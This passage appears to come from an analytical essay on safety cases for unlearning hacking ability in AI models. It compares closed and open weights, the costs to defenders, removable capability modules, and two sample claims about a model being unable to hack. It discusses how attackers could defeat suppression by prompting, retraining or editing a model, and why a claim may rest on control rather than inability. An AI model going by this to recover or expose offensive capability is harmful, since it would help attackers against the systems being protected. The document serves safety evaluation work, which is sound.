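| What an attacker can do | Change prompts, scaffold, tools and documents | All of that, and retrain or edit the model |
| Whether suppression could be enough | Possibly, if determined prompting doesn't defeat it | No |
| Testing needed | Thorough elicitation without retraining, plus evidence that the weights are secure | Retraining up to the attacker's budget |
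| If the claim turns out to be wrong | The developer can restrict or withdraw the model | Copies remain in use |
| How long the claim must hold | Until the next review | As long as anyone can run a copy |

Clymer and colleagues' standard for an inability claim requires that a model remain incapable even if someone publishes it and trains it for the task. The first developer omits the retraining test because users can't retrain the model, so by this standard its argument relies on control rather than inability, and it has to show that the weights are secure. That can still be a good argument, but the developer shouldn't describe it as proof that the model can't hack.

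The second developer has a harder problem than paying for a more expensive test. Goemans and colleagues note that nobody can effectively take an open model offline, so its safety case needs more foresight. The developer has to consider how scaffolds, training data and computing prices might change over several years. The developer can put an expiry date on the claim so that readers know when to stop trusting it, but people who have downloaded the model can keep using it after that date.

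### What removal takes from defenders

Even if a developer could remove a model's hacking ability, doing so might cause harm. Security teams have long attacked their own systems to find flaws before someone else does. Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders will need AI agents that can do this, because attackers will have them anyway.

Their argument compares an attacker's costs with the gains. If each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the average cost of a success is $c/p$. At $5 per attempt, lowering the success rate from 30% to 18%, as in the earlier example, raises the cost of a success from about $17 to about $28. That increase is small for an attacker who gains $1,000 from each success, and even at a 1% success rate the cost is only $500. An attacker can afford many failures across thousands of targets, while a defender who misses one flaw may lose everything it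 exposes.

If a public model loses its hacking ability, small companies and volunteers who maintain free software lose a tool they could use to check their own code. Criminals who can train models, or who use an open model that never went through unlearning, lose much less. This objection to unlearning is strongest when attackers can already get comparable open models. If a developer's model is well ahead of anything attackers can get elsewhere, removing the ability from the public version could give defenders time to repair flaws.

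Zhuo and colleagues want developers to grade versions of a model by offensive ability and release each to a matching tier of users, rather than give everyone a hacking agent. The strongest versions would work only in isolated, audited test networks. Their findings would go into patches and into defensive agents that anyone could use. Developers could do this and still remove offensive ability from a public model, as long as a capable version exists and the right people can use it.

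Removable modules, as in GRAM, could make such an arrangement cheaper, because the developer would train only one model. Roland and colleagues say that modules can be combined, so a customer might get access to two sensitive subjects but not a third. A competing method, FT-LoRA, adds small sets of trainable weights to a model. It matched filtering about as closely as GRAM did, but Roland and colleagues say that it can't combine subjects this way and handles incomplete labels less well. They say both of these advantages of GRAM need further study.

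If a model's cyber capability sits in a separate module, the safety claim is about the model with that module switched off, and that model needs the same hands-on tests as an unlearned one. Someone also has to decide who gets the module. The Frontier Model Forum notes that people can fabricate credentials or change employers, and that small organisations may be unable to meet strict vetting requirements. These organisations are among the defenders for whom Zhuo and colleagues' objection matters most.

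### Two sample claims

A developer relying on the exam alone might write this:

> After unlearning, our model scores 26% on WMDP-Cyber, where guessing scores 25%. It therefore cannot carry out cyberattacks.

The exam score may be accurate, but a knowledge exam can't show that the model is unable to hack. The developer doesn't specify an attacker, reports no attempt to recover the unlearned knowledge, and sets no limit on how or for how long people may use the model. A single successful break-in, on any system and with any amount of help, would therefore disprove the claim.

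Here is an invented claim that a developer could defend:

> This claim covers version 3.2 of our model, served through our interface without fine-tuning, and an attacker who spends up to $500 on each target. We estimate that the model, working as an agent, can break into at most 1% of systems like those in our test. Outside experts chose 300 tasks to resemble attacks on small company networks, using only tasks published after the model's training ended. With our filters off, the model solved none of them in ten attempts each, at $50 per attempt. It had tuned prompts, notes on the removed subjects, web search and standard security tools. Under the same conditions, the original model solved 31% of the tasks and a control-unlearned model solved 27%. The claim assumes our weights remain secure, and it does not cover new kinds of attack or campaigns against large numbers of targets. It expires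 after six months, or earlier if we change the model, allow fine-tuning, or learn of a method that raises its score.

The 1% is the 95% upper bound on the success rate after 300 attempts that all failed. Someone who attacked 500 similar systems at that rate would have about a 99% chance of breaking into at least one, so the developer has to exclude large campaigns from the claim and deal with them by monitoring accounts. The test is also expensive, since 3,000 attempts at $50 each cost $150,000 for the unlearned model alone.

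A critic could still dispute this claim, for example by arguing that the tasks are easier or harder than real networks, that $500 is too low, or that a better scaffold already exists. The developer could test each objection and would have to narrow or withdraw the claim if the model succeeded.

The other two models' scores show that the tasks were within reach before unlearning and that general damage explains little of the drop. But the estimate of inability comes from the 300 failures. If the developer later published the weights, it would need to retrain the model with an attacker's budget and run the tasks again, because the existing results don't cover a model that users can change.
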